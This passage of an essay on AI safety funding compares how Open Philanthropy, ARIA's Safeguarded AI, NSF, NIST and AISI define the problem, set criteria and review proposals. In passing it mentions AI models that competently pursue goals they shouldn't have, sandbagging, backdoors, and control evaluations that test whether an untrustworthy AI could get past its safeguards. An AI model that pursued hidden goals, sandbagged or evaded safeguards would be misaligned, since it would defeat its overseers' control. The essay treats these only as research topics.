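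### Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas

A longer list of topics lets a funder be more specific about what it wants. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. It starred eight areas as favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that proposals in them would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to the listed areas.

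Open Philanthropy wrote in the call that the listed areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and were not meant to be the most important ones. Choosing topics this way is sensible if a funder wants competent reviews, but a framing that nobody on the staff knows well is unlikely to make the list. If the funder never pays for such work, its staff have less reason to learn about it.

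Open Philanthropy also explained the two scenarios behind its choices. In one, AI agents with roughly human abilities develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, AI becomes far more capable than people, and today's safety methods stop working. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to these scenarios.

The second scenario is a little hard to reconcile with the daggers. Open Philanthropy wrote that making superhuman AI safe seemed to require fundamental research and a more principled theory, which is close to what MIRI had argued. Yet two of the three daggered areas were new approaches to aligning superintelligence and conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. Open Philanthropy may have expected few good proposals in these areas, or found them hard to judge. But it starred one fairly theoretical topic, estimating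 how often a model will misbehave in situations too rare to find by testing. So Open Philanthropy was willing to fund theory, but favoured theory about the neural networks that companies already build.

Funders also frame the problem through their detailed criteria for each area. For work on inputs that make language models misbehave, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) requires "competent violations", in which the model skilfully pursues a goal it shouldn't have. It excludes cases in which the model merely misunderstands or makes things up, because Open Philanthropy expects developers to fix incompetent failures as they make their models more capable.

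That reason is a forecast that reviewers could reasonably dispute. Someone who thinks careless mistakes will remain common, or will do serious harm before they disappear, would want to fund the research this criterion excludes. But once the criterion is on the form, reviewers only have to decide whether the misbehaviour is competent, because Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors have already had the argument about which failures matter.

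However, the criteria make proposals much easier to compare. A control evaluation tests whether an untrustworthy AI could get past its safeguards, and every proposal for one must describe realistic tasks, a team that designs the safeguards and a team that tries to defeat them. A reviewer with ten such proposals can ask which has the strongest attacking team, and reviewers are more likely to agree on that than on whether control research is worthwhile.

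The first stage also required only 300 words from applicants, who could expect a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy told people to apply even if they were unsure, partly because it wanted to gauge demand. This helps draw applications from people with an unfamiliar framing who might otherwise not bother, although 300 words leave little space to explain one.

### Safeguarded AI and its changing thesis

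At the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funder of ambitious research, a single programme director can set the problem for a whole programme by writing a thesis about what to achieve and how. The director then selects projects that would advance the thesis. ARIA's AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, began with a thesis by David Dalrymple. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees of safety, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeeper" systems that can verify its safety.

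The first call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 projects in its first year. ARIA asked for mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could describe part of the world, specify what counts as safe, and check proofs that an AI controller meets the specification. It was willing to consider unfamiliar methods if they addressed a similar range of problems, but was unlikely to want approaches that conflicted with probabilistic or causal modelling. Before full review, it rejected proposals that were clearly out of scope.

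Under the process that ARIA (2024) published, no expert reviewer can advance or reject a proposal. The director and at least three other experts, at least two of whom must come from outside ARIA, assess each full proposal. They mark each criterion and give an overall score that isn't a sum or average of those marks. After meeting with the reviewers, the director recommends a set of projects, justifies the choice to colleagues and sends the recommendation to the chief executive for approval.

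A split panel at ARIA therefore can't block a project the director believes in. ARPA-E's directors had similar freedom and used it without an obvious loss. But ARIA's director also writes the thesis that defines a good project, so a mistaken thesis could affect the call, the criteria and the final choice. Colleagues who question the director's selections check whether the projects serve the programme's objective, not whether the objective is right.

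The programme has since changed. Dalrymple had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use the new mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and the chief executive agreed.

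ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. It also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* webpage says AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who took over as director, published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million of the programme's £59 million.

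The criteria changed along with the problem. The 2024 theory call was mainly for well-defined mathematical questions and left most software development to later calls. Applicants for the cybersecurity projects would have to show they could carry their work towards large-scale deployment, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* archive. A pure mathematician might have done well under the first criteria and badly under the second with work of the same quality.

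Dalrymple's own opinions have moved further. *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution interview from after he became a technical adviser to the programme, reports that he had lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe to 5%. He had also become interested in moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, as a route to alignment. A programme based on one person's framing is vulnerable to changes in that person's views, although ARIA attributes its own change of direction to the speed of AI progress.

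A written thesis made it easier for ARIA to notice that its assumptions had failed and to say which ones. A funder with a vague remit could have kept funding the old work without admitting that the reasons for it no longer held. ARIA let the existing application projects finish, but researchers who had prepared for the cancelled competitions lost their chance, however well their proposals might have scored, because ARIA had changed its mind about the problem.

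### An engineering definition of safety

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a more conventional review, but a specialised call can still determine what counts as safety. Its 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learning components. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to it.

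Every proposal had to describe the learned components, define safety for the whole system in plain language, state the conditions under which the system would be safe, and explain how to test this. NSF required a separate section with a set heading for each of the four, and returned without review any proposal that lacked one. It also ruled out all research on defending systems against adversaries and work that improved safety only by making a system more accurate.

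These rules suit engineers who work on self-driving cars or medical devices. They suit agent foundations much less well, because an idealised reasoner like FairBot has no learned components to describe. The rule about adversaries would also have caused problems for some proposals on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Two years later, Open Philanthropy starred that topic in its own call, so the same donor can support two calls that set different limits on what counts as safety research.

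NSF ran the review and made the funding decisions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the unsigned reviews and panel summaries, but they had no vote on individual proposals. Any influence they had on the choice of research came mainly through the programme's goals, which the call describes as building on the joint goals of all three organisations. The first round funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, according to ExecutiveGov. NSF has since archived the call.

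### The dispute over grants at NIST

If a public agency hasn't settled its definition of safety, politicians may ask about it. In December 2023, six leaders of the US House science committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about research funding through its new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the signatories.

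Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) quotes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by outside criticism. The letter also mentioned "significant disagreement" over the field's scope, taxonomies and definitions. The lawmakers feared that NIST would pay for research that used invalid tests, failed to reduce risks or was kept secret by companies, and they asked for a briefing.

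Part of the dispute was about who would get the money. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report on the letter, quotes an unnamed policy professional who objected to the think tank RAND receiving government money while also taking money from Open Philanthropy. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process.

An open competition would address the complaint about favouritism, but not the one about definitions. The lawmakers wanted NIST to hold AI safety research to the same standards of scientific merit as other federal research. Reviewers can use those standards to judge a study's methods, but someone still has to decide whether the study is about the right risk. If NIST had run an open competition with reviewers from only one side of the field, it could have met every procedural demand and still funded only research that defined the problem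 one way.

More recently, the US government has moved to check relevance after review. An executive order of August 2025 requires federal grants to match the president's priorities. Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *FYI science policy news*, report that a rule proposed in May 2026 would put this into effect and give political appointees the final say before an agency issues a grant. Applicants can read a remit before they write a proposal, but they would find it harder to plan for a decision about priorities made after review.

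### Narrow or open?

How the three earlier example proposals fare depends heavily on the call for proposals. The table shows how each set of rules would probably apply to them, before any reviewer has judged the quality of the work.

| Call | FairBot bound | Sandbagging test | Police facial-recognition audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Possible, if the applicant links it to collusion between AI agents | Fits | Probably outside |
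| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Outside the list, or in an area with a high bar | Close to a listed area | Outside the list |
| Safeguarded AI theory call, 2024 | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| NSF | Outside, since nothing in it learns | Possible, with a precise definition of safety | Error rates might fit, but interviews and appeals would not |

A narrow remit saves everyone time. Applicants know what the funder wants, the funder can choose reviewers with the right expertise, and the proposals are similar enough to rank. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is stricter than most of these calls. The institute rejects proposals outside the grant's four focus areas, and holds proposals inside them to a much higher standard if they don't match the kinds of work the call describes.

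It is hard to measure how much good work a narrow remit excludes, because most of the people it excludes never apply. Suppose 100 researchers have good ideas within framing Y. Ninety read the call and give up, and staff reject the other ten as out of scope. The funder's records will show ten rejections, although the remit excluded all 100. Some researchers will instead describe their work in the funder's terms, as the FairBot applicant could by emphasising collusion. Marks for relevance then partly reflect how well applicants can reword their proposals.

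An open remit attracts proposals that frame the problem in more ways, but the choice between those framings isn't neutral, because it depends on the reviewers and therefore on whoever picks them. A narrow remit at least makes the funder's preference public, so rejected applicants can argue with it or apply elsewhere.

Several narrow calls can cover more ground than one open call while keeping the proposals in each comparable. Each call can have its own budget, criteria and reviewers. AISI's *Grants* page describes two calls besides the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, and a separate programme has funded 20 projects on how AI interacts with wider social and economic systems. The police audit would have had a better chance in the second than in the Alignment Project.

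A call of any breadth should also address possible harm, because a funder may struggle to object later to something it never mentioned. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) describes a US case in which housing officials used a federal grant to buy cameras with facial recognition, and members of Congress asked the funding agency to step in. The agency found that the officials had broken no rules, since the grant programme banned neither AI tools nor other uses of the equipment. ARIA's criteria require applicants to identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks and plan for them. AISI's first-stage criteria mention risks only as part of feasibility.

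### What funders publish about disagreement

These funders publish plenty about what they want but very little about how far their reviewers agreed. AISI's announcement gives the numbers of applications and awards and links to a full list of winners, but it omits the reviewers' scores, how widely those scores varied, and how often the moderation board or an individual funder departed from the reviewers' opinion. ARIA's process document explains who may overrule whom, but not how often this happens. Open Philanthropy's call describes how staff will investigate proposals, but not what they do when they disagree.

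NSF tells its applicants more, sending each one the full text of the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision. An applicant can see whether one reviewer doubted the method while another doubted the purpose. But NSF treats the reviews as confidential, so outsiders can't compare them across the programme.

Funders have reasons for this secrecy. Reviewers may be less candid if they expect their comments to become public, and in a small field, readers could often guess who wrote them. Publishing aggregate figures would carry much less risk. AISI could report the number of applications and awards in each priority area, because it asked every applicant to choose the area that best described their project. It could also report how many applications failed on relevance alone, and how widely the reviewers' scores for the 101 full proposals varied. The Survival and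 Flourishing Fund's breakdowns of its grants and Open Philanthropy's published reviews of MIRI show that alignment funders can disclose disagreement.
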